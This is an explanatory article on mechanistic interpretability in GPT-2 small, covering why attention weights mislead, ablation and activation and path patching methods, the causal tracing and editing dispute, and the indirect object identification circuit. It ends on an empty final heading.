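# Sparse causal circuits in transformers, and why attention weights mislead

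## What is a circuit inside a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, including the ones in ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, it scores every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training sets the numbers inside it, so its builders do not know in advance how it will arrive at a given answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining the model's computation. One of their main ideas is the circuit, a subset of the model's parts and the connections between them that carries out a particular task.

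For many narrow tasks the circuit appears to be small, but finding it takes work, because a researcher has to interfere with one part after another and see whether the answer changes. Attention weights look like a shortcut to an explanation, because they are tables of numbers showing which earlier words each attention head draws on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a wave of work around 2019 that visualized these tables, and the dispute that followed over whether they explain what the model does.

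### One sentence, from tokens to scores

The usual test case is the unfinished sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called this task indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights (the numbers set by training), which is small by today's standards. Its basic design is still standard, and it is small enough to analyze part by part.

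The model first splits the text into tokens. Here each word is one token and so is the comma, for a total of sixteen. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at every position.

Each layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention layer goes first; in GPT-2 small it consists of twelve attention heads working side by side. An MLP block goes second (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position on its own). After twelve layers the vector at any position is a plain sum,

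$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers mostly fold into the neighbouring weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one component writes into it stays there unless a later component removes it.

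The model predicts the next token by turning the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a demonstration from TransformerLens, a software library for looking inside language models, GPT-2 small gives Mary a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70 per cent on this sentence.

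The vector at the last position starts as the embedding of the word "to", which contains no information about Mary. MLP blocks process each position separately, so only an attention head can move the name there from an earlier position.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j .$$

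The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. These shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each $i$. The projected value $\tilde v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended to token $j$ alone. The sum stops at $i$ because each position in this type of model can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The two factors come from different weights. For the first, the head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the residual stream at position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ from the stream at each position $j$, and compares them:

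$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

with $d$ the length of these vectors. This is the query-key part of the head, and it decides where the head reads. For the second factor, the head multiplies the stream at position $j$ by two further matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$. This is the output-value part, and it decides what the head writes.

The table of the $a_{ij}$ is the head's attention pattern, and one cell is a token link. A sixteen-token sentence has 136 links in every head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so even this short prompt produces almost 20,000 links.

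Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts of a head are separable. In their thought experiment, they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, what a head writes is a linear function of the vectors it reads, and one can study that function without asking how the pattern was produced.

GPT-2 small contains an example of why the separation matters. Wang and colleagues found three heads in its late layers that attend from the last position to the name Mary and raise Mary's score. Across many such sentences, their average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59. Two other heads attend to names in the same way but lower the score, so the attention patterns alone do not show which heads help produce the right answer. To check what each head writes, the researchers passed the residual stream at a name token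 through the head's output-value part alone, as if the head had attended only to that token. For the three helpful heads, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95 per cent of trials. For the other two, it was among the top five in 98 per cent of trials after the researchers flipped the sign of the matrix.

### The model as a graph

The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can split the input to any component into the starting vector and the output of each earlier component. Each of these terms counts as a separate connection, or edge. A head in layer 9 therefore has a direct edge from a head in layer 2, regardless of the layers between them. The components and edges form a directed graph without loops, running from the tokens to the logits.

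A head multiplies its input by three different matrices, to make queries, keys and values, so an edge can enter it in three places. Take a late head that has to find Mary from the last position:

- Through the query: an earlier head has written into the last position that John already occurred twice. The late head's query then matches Mary's key better than John's.
- Through the key: an earlier head has added information to the position of a name, for instance about the word before it, and this makes the position easier or harder for the late head to find.
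- Through the value: an earlier head has added something to the position of a name, and the late head carries it along when it reads there.

Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition, and they treat V-composition as quite different from the other two. Edges into the query or key change the receiving head's attention pattern, while an edge into the value changes only the information that head moves.

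How many edges a model has depends on how finely one draws the graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) puts the figure for GPT-2 small at 32,000. With layers numbered from 0, a head in layer $\ell$ can receive the starting vector and 13 outputs (twelve heads and one MLP block) from each of the $\ell$ layers before it, and each can enter as a query, key or value input. This gives 31,320 edges into the 144 heads. Another 1,014 run into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output, for a total of 32,491. Ignoring the distinction between query, key and value reduces the total to 11,611, while giving every token position or every neuron its own node makes it far larger.

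A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues test whether a circuit is responsible by removing the contribution of every node outside it, running what is left as a small model in its own right, and looking at the answer. Their circuit for the John and Mary task has 26 heads, which is 18 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small. They also report its size as 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position. Both figures are correct, so interpreting such a percentage requires knowing what was counted.

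*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) points out that the definition of "circuit" varies across the literature; some papers use the word for the query-key or output-value matrices of a single head. Definitions also differ on whether a circuit must be minimal. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes circuit discovery as a search for a minimal subgraph. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components and only test that the set they found is enough. The second description fits most published circuits better, because 32,000 edges have too many subsets to check.

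### Four things called sparse

"Sparse" means having few active parts, and papers in this area apply the word to at least four kinds of part.

A task may use few of a model's edges. GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and for this task the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. The search did not change the model, so the other edges still carry signals, and other tasks may well depend on them.

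In an ordinary transformer, a head links each token to every earlier one, because softmax gives every earlier token some share of attention, however small. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made these links sparse by putting an on-off gate on each one in two trained models, then training the models further with a penalty on open gates. GPT-2 ended with 0.22 per cent of its links active, and OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights, with 0.44 per cent. Prediction error on ordinary text hardly rose (from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2). The paper calls a token link an "attention edge", which can be confusing because a token link joins two tokens inside one head, whereas an edge in the graph joins two components.

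Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Here a node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is one nonzero entry in a weight matrix. A circuit that closes a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Those 9 edges aren't comparable to the 68 above, because a single edge between two heads of GPT-2 passes through tens of thousands of weights.

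Finally, a vector may have few active features. A feature is a structure in the model's internal vectors, often a direction, that corresponds to some concept. Researchers train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate a vector $h$ as $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and $z$ has only a few nonzero entries. Barez and colleagues warn that this makes the vector's description in terms of the dictionary sparse, but not the vector itself.

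None of these properties guarantees another. A head with one active token link may still carry a value that dozens of earlier components helped produce, and a model with almost no zero weights may use only a few edges for a given task. Draye and colleagues found smaller circuits after reducing the number of token links, but that is an experimental result about their models and does not follow from the definitions.

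### Two prompts and one number

To tell whether a part of the model is responsible for an answer, researchers compare the model's answers on a matched pair of inputs. The clean prompt is the original sentence, and the corrupted prompt changes only the fact that decides the answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) make the corrupted prompt by replacing the second John with Mary, so Mary gives the milk away and the right answer becomes John. Both prompts are normal sentences with the same length and grammar.

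The choice of corruption limits what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing the two will reveal components that process the person's identity, but will miss any that make the answer a country, since both prompts are completed by a country. Similarly, swapping the second John for Mary reveals how the model selects between the two names, but not what makes it predict a name.

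The measure that goes with such a pair is the logit difference,

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}.$$

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences of this type, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time. Its average probability for the right name was only 49 per cent because many other words can follow "to", and the logit difference ignores those.

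The logit difference also suits the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs. Apart from the final normalisation, logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so each component contributes its own amount to the difference. Probabilities aren't additive in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference for this reason, but warn that it can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so an intervention that simply damages the model may look like an improvement. They advise checking the two logits separately.

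Explaining the model's behaviour on the John and Mary sentence requires finding which components and edges change the logit difference when a researcher changes them. The attention pattern is not enough to identify them, partly because it records $a_{ij}$ but omits $\tilde v_j$, the other term in the head equation. It therefore doesn't show how much a head writes or which name its output favours, and a head can give most of its attention to a token that adds almost nothing. The pattern also leaves out the MLP blocks and doesn't show whether any later component uses the head's output. An edge that enters through the value can carry the deciding information without changing any of the receiving head's attention weights.

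## How does removing or replacing a part show what it causes?

A researcher can run a trained model repeatedly on the same sentence, overwrite any internal value partway through, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the answer changes, the overwritten part was a cause of the original answer, at least on that sentence. The size of the change also depends on the replacement value, and much of the disagreement between published results comes from using different replacement values.

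### What to put in a removed part's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines and compares several ways to remove a head. Setting the head's output to zero looks like the natural one, because the residual stream is a sum and setting a term to zero is the same as leaving it out.

| Ablation | Replacement for the part's real output | What the damage measures |
|---|---|---|
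| Zero | A vector of zeros | The effect of everything the part writes, including anything it writes on every prompt |
| Mean | The part's average output over many prompts of the task | The effect of how its output varies between prompts |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | The effect of using another prompt's information |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt without the deciding fact | The effect of that fact |
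| Optimal | The one constant vector that does the least damage | How much worse the model must do without this part's information |

Zero and mean ablation can give different results when a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt. Such a head carries no information about any particular sentence, so mean ablation leaves the answer unchanged. Zero ablation may still make the answer wrong, because the later layers were trained with that vector always present and may respond to its absence in ways unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning as an activation, and call mean ablation "slightly more principled".

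Li and Janson measure a part's importance as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_{A \leftarrow a}(x),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_{A \leftarrow a}(x)$ is its output with the value $a$ in place of component $A$'s real output, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance between the two. They argue that a replacement can increase $\Delta$ in two ways. One is deletion: the model loses information about the prompt that it needed. The other they call spoofing, where the replacement itself carries misleading information. It may make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it may clash with what the other components carry and produce a state that no training text ever produced. Only deletion is evidence that the part mattered. Resample ablation is a good illustration of spoofing, since it always inserts a value the model really computes,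 but a head that should carry "Mary" may now carry "Alice".

This is why they argue for optimal ablation. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt deletes all the information the part carries about the prompt. If one such replacement does less damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing. So they use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for the constant that does the least damage. A random replacement can't do better, because its damage is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than the best one.

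On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did far less damage than the older methods. For the median component, it did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling, and 11.1 per cent as much as zeroing. If the argument is right, most of the damage that the three older methods measured here came from spoofing. Optimal ablation ranked components similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation.

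Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimal constant might switch on a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think this unlikely when the task is complex. They also doubt that an experimenter can change one of the model's internal values without creating a combination it has never produced, because the values nearly determine one another. The choice of replacement affects the scores of whole circuits as well as single heads.

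The measured effect of removing a part can depend on what replaces it. An informal 2026 experiment looked at Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active when a word or phrase repeats. Zeroing the output of head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57 per cent, which on its own could suggest that the head drives the feature. But replacing the same output with its mean raised the activity by 7 per cent. One plausible reading is that the feature depends on the constant part of the head's output and not on information the head takes from a particular prompt. The two methods agreed for head 6, where ablation lowered a different feature by about 30 per cent either way. The experiment covered a single layer of a single model and didn't try resampling.

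### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching takes its replacement from the other prompt of a matched pair. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one head carries the information that decides between Mary and John. The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt, where Mary is right, and store the head's output. Say the logit difference is 4.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, where John is right. Say the logit difference, still Mary minus John, is −1.
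3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite this head's output with the stored one. Say the logit difference is now 2.5.

Zhang and Nanda express the result as a share of the distance between the first two runs:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.5 - (-1)}{4 - (-1)} = 0.70 .$$

Restoring the head's clean output recovers 70 per cent of the difference, but that doesn't make the head responsible for 70 per cent of the answer, and the shares for different heads needn't add up to 100. A late head's stored output includes whatever earlier heads contributed to it in the clean run. If an early head passes its result to a late one, restoring either may recover most of the difference, so adding their shares counts the same information twice. A head that works against the right answer can have a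 negative share.

Researchers call this direction denoising, because it puts clean values into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, running the clean prompt and overwriting the head's output with its corrupted output. If the logit difference then falls from 4 to 0.5, corrupting the head has removed 70 per cent of the distance. The two percentages match only because the numbers were invented that way. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models (models trained to score answers), uses noising by default and suggests zero ablation only where no matched pair exists.

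Results also depend on which token differs between the prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second John and measured patching by the logit difference, they found only one of the three late heads that raise Mary's score. When they changed the first John and Mary, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. Changing the second John traces information about which name repeats, while changing the first John and Mary traces information about what the names are.

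Probability is a poor measure for such experiments, partly because it can't go below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, Mary's probability already averaged only 0.03, so a head that lowers it could take away at most 0.03 on average. They found both of the heads known to lower Mary's score when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

### Backups and parts needed together

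Researchers usually noise or denoise one part at a time, so each method can miss parts that matter. Suppose two parts of a toy circuit, A and B, feed a third part, C, which produces the right answer. In one version, C works if either A or B does (an OR). In the other, C needs both (an AND).

| Experiment | C needs A or B | C needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A alone, or B alone, in a clean run | Answer survives; A and B both look irrelevant | Answer breaks; A and B both show up |
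| Restore A alone, or B alone, in a corrupted run | Answer returns; A and B both show up | Answer stays wrong; A and B both look irrelevant |

The OR case comes up in real models as backup heads. Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated a head that normally copies Mary's name, another head that had been doing little took over. Such backups tend to be incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so ablating the original part still had a visible effect, though less than a third of its true size. The AND case comes up whenever two pieces of information have to be combined, for example when an MLP block completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" only if an attention head has brought it the word "Nobel".

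Corrupting parts in pairs would reveal a simple backup. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but if backups have backups of their own, there are soon too many possible groups to test. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation: search for a circuit once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the results. Edges that appear only in the noising search should belong to ANDs, and edges that appear only in the denoising search should belong to ORs. Edges that appear in both should each add to the effect independently.

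They tested this sorting on the John and Mary task by removing one or two edges into the same component. For supposed AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For supposed OR edges, removing one did little damage. For independent edges, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. This is what the logic predicts, but the sorting depends on the two circuits being about the same size. If the noising circuit has many more edges, some independent edges are labelled as ANDs only because the other circuit was too small to include them.

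### Causal tracing and the editing dispute

One of the best-known uses of patching is an attempt to find where a language model stores facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, completes correctly. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The paper's method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a second prompt.

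In the clean runs, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent. For the corrupted runs, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and averaged the results over ten draws of noise per prompt. The probability fell to 8.47 per cent. They then kept the noise but restored the clean residual stream vector at a single token and layer, and repeated this for every token at each of the 48 layers.

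Restoring vectors near the end of the network at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then. More surprisingly, restoring vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had a strong effect. Restoring one vector there, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise had removed. To see which components were involved, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. They restored ten neighbouring layers together, because single layers had almost no effect on their own. At this site, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, while attention reached only 1.6. They concluded that middle-layer MLP blocks recall facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

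How sharply the effect concentrates in those layers depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment using ordinary prompts about a different subject instead of noise, for example replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The clear peak near layer 16, which had been two to five times higher with noise, mostly disappeared. They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways beyond hiding the subject. On the John and Mary task, the late name heads normally give Mary 0.58 of their attention, but with noise on the second John they split it between Mary (0.26) and John (0.21). Swapping the name leaves this mechanism working, and the heads attend to the other name.

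Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring several layers together produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers restored one at a time. The larger effect may be real, because neighbouring layers may do together what none can do alone, but the result applies to the group and not to the layer at its centre. They do not dismiss the noise results as illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks the swapped prompts gave the sharper peaks.

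Li and Janson tried a third kind of corruption, replacing the subject with an optimal constant. For attention at the last token, the best group of five layers recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, compared with 20.2 per cent under noise, while the share recovered by a stretch of earlier layers fell from 7.0 per cent to 1.7. So a gentler corruption doesn't always make the effect harder to localize.

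Meng and colleagues also supported their conclusion with an editing method called ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to the weights of one MLP block so that the model recalls a new fact about a subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On 7,500 test facts, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in almost every case after the edit, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when the prompt was rephrased. Edits carried over best to new wordings when they targeted the last subject token in the middle layers, which is roughly the location tracing had identified.

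That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

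ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even when they designed the editing task to resemble tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, tracing added only about 3 points.

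The result undermines the common inferences that the layer with the strongest tracing effect is the best one to edit and that a successful edit confirms where a fact was stored. It doesn't refute the tracing measurements, which show where information about the fact is present while the model computes its answer. An edit at another layer may well be able to override that information, since every layer adds to the same stream. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact, which is consistent with the later finding. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing was useful for picking out the last subject token, where ROME works best on average. Both studies deal only with short factual statements in English, and the editing results cover models of up to six billion weights.

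### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes what every later component reads from it, which is equivalent to patching all of its outgoing edges at once. This can hide which connections matter. Suppose heads A and B both affect the answer, and B reads from A. A might matter only because B passes its information on, or A might affect the answer directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching whole components does not distinguish these two arrangements. Path patching can separate them because it changes only what one chosen component receives from A.

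Wang and colleagues introduced the technique for the John and Mary circuit. To measure how a sending head affects a receiving head, they store the outputs of all heads on the clean and corrupted prompts. They then run the clean prompt again, replacing the sender's output with its corrupted one and freezing every other head at its clean output, and record what the receiver would compute from this altered input. Finally, they run the clean prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally. The change in the logit difference is the sender's effect through that receiver.

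Freezing the other heads stops the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. But Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute, so in their version an "edge" between two heads includes both the direct connection and any paths from sender to receiver through MLP blocks.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths through a network. They explain it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, the output is

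$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. To test the claim that the second layer makes no use of the first layer's result, one replaces $x$ with another input $x'$ in that one place:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

The claim holds if the output stays the same for many choices of $x'$. These replacements don't change the first layer's direct contribution to the output, which is the third $x$ in the formula.

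Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to a well-known explanation of induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If a text contains "Nathan" and later an "N", an induction head helps predict "athan". In the simplest version of the explanation, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head then finds the token marked "N" and copies it. In a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, they kept only the paths this explanation requires and replaced the input on all other paths into the induction heads. The explanation accounted for 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect on prediction error. This rose to 48.6 per cent after adjustments that included letting the induction heads also use what first-layer heads had written about the same tokens.

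The measure is strict because it counts improvements and losses on individual tokens equally as errors, so they can't cancel out. Even so, the simple explanation left out more than half of what these heads did, in a model with only sixteen heads. Ordinary patching of whole heads could have confirmed that the right heads were involved without revealing how much the explanation missed.

Path patching takes a lot of computation because it requires separate runs for each edge on many prompts. GPT-2 small has 32,000 edges and larger models have far more, so some search methods estimate the effects from gradients instead.

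### An audit of head ablation

All of these experiments depend on the code changing the part the researcher means to change. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing piece of ablation code for GPT-2 models and found that it did not change the intended part.

In GPT-2 small, each of the twelve heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. The first 64 numbers in the vector come from the first head, but the projection mixes all twelve heads into each number it outputs. The code attached its hook (a function that edits values during a run) after the projection, so when it was supposed to zero one head, it zeroed 64 of the mixed numbers instead. The mistake is easy to overlook because zeroing those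 numbers still changes the model's output.

Huang compared the faulty method with the correct one on a simple copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the two lists again had no heads in common.

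The second problem is that accuracy can miss the effect of removing a part. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right and 0.0 per cent of a set of simple additions used as a comparison task, so removing a part can't lower its accuracy on the additions. On the copying task, removing a head could change the model's confidence a good deal without changing its top answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still change in both cases.

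With the correct method and this measure, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the chosen set, so the effect of these heads on copying is real and repeatable.

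These heads may not be specific to copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage could disturb whatever the model does later. To test this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the additions from its effect on copying. The mean difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones, but random sets did at least as well often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to report whatever the outcome, the difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The chosen heads passed the same test in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001), so the failure may be particular to GPT-2 small or to the choice of additions as the comparison. Huang used only zero ablation, and it would be worth repeating the audit with means or matched prompts because the replacement value can matter a lot.

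### Checks for a claim about one head

Few published claims about single heads come with all of the following, and most of the checks are cheap.

- **The hook:** Test it before running the experiment. Huang's code confirms on a small model that the hook zeroes the chosen head's numbers, leaves the others alone, and has no effect once removed.
- **The replacement:** Use a matched prompt where one exists, and otherwise compare at least two kinds of ablation. An effect that appears only with zeros may come from a constant.
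- **The direction:** Patch both ways. If corrupting a head does nothing but restoring it helps, look for a backup by corrupting several heads together.
- **The measure:** Choose one that still has room to move, such as the log-probability where accuracy is near 0 or 100 per cent.
- **The comparison:** Select heads on one set of prompts, measure them on another, and set the result beside that of random heads from the same layers.
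- **The task:** Ablate the same head on an unrelated task that the model can actually do. Without this, a large effect may only mean that the head is important to everything.

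## What does a circuit traced by hand look like?

The John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 small is the founding example of circuit research on language models. When Wang and colleagues published it in 2022, they knew of no more detailed end-to-end account of a behaviour in a transformer language model, and researchers have tested new methods on it ever since. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, call it a "model organism" for tracing studies, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model.

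Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect them directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the first layers. Their corrupted prompts kept the sentence but replaced its names with three unrelated ones, as in "After Alice and Tom went to the store, Beth gave a bottle of milk to". Because no name repeats, patching from such a prompt removes the information that singles out Mary.

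The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, sorted into seven groups. These heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

| Group | Heads | Attention pattern | What the heads write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | From the last word, "to", to Mary | The name they read |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From "to" to Mary | The name they read, with its sign reversed |
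| Backup name movers | 8 | Mixed; four resemble name movers | Names, mainly once the name movers are gone |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | From "to" to the second John | A signal to avoid the first John |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | From the second John to the first | Where the first John is |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second John to "and", the word after the first John | Where the first John is |
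| Previous token heads | 2 | From "and" to the first John | That the word before "and" was John |

### Heads that copy a name

The first step was to patch the path from each head straight to the logits. Patching the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), caused a large drop in the logit difference. Patching the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, caused a large rise.

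The output-value tests described earlier showed that the name movers copy the names they attend to. An average head does this in less than 20 per cent of trials. Wang and colleagues also found that, on individual prompts, the more attention a name mover gave to a name, the more strongly it wrote that name (correlation above 0.81). So once the output test has shown what these three heads write, their attention weights are a fair guide to how strongly they write it.

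### Heads that steer the copying

Both names are in the sentence, so the model needs a way to direct the name movers to Mary. Wang and colleagues expected the deciding information to enter through the query, because the value part of a name mover just copies names, and Mary appears too early for her position to hold much information about which name will repeat. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, called the S-inhibition heads. From the last word, they attend to the second John with an average weight of 0.51.

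When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first John and less to Mary. The attention pattern changed because the edges they cut feed into the name movers' queries. The name movers still copy whichever name they attend to, so attending more to John raises John's logit.

To learn what the S-inhibition heads write, the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Exchanging the first two names moves the first John but leaves John as the repeated name. Putting new names in the same places keeps the positions but loses the name. Making Mary the giver inverts both kinds of information. Combining these changes gave six cases, with the following logit differences:

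| Name information | Position as in the original | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum describes all six cases, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal logit difference:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t .$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or inverted name information. The name movers therefore depend more on where the repeated name first occurred than on what it is. When both are inverted, the model prefers John almost as strongly as it normally prefers Mary, and the name movers attend to the first John. Adding text before the sentence made almost no difference (3.57 against 3.56), which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two Johns rather than an absolute position.

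### Heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads write information about the position of the first John but mostly attend to the second, so an earlier head must have put that information at the second John. Wang and colleagues found four such heads by patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values. Two are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second John to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first John. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more heads with blurrier versions of the same attention patterns. The induction heads depend on previous token heads, which were found by patching the paths into the induction heads' keys.

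To check that these heads supply the position signal, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts with altered positions. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

The paper lists gaps in its account. Wang and colleagues did not establish why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads write a position when they usually predict the next token. They also left the MLP blocks in place throughout. Removing any single MLP block after the first does little harm, but removing all of them after the first gives a logit difference of −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task without the later MLP blocks.

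### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

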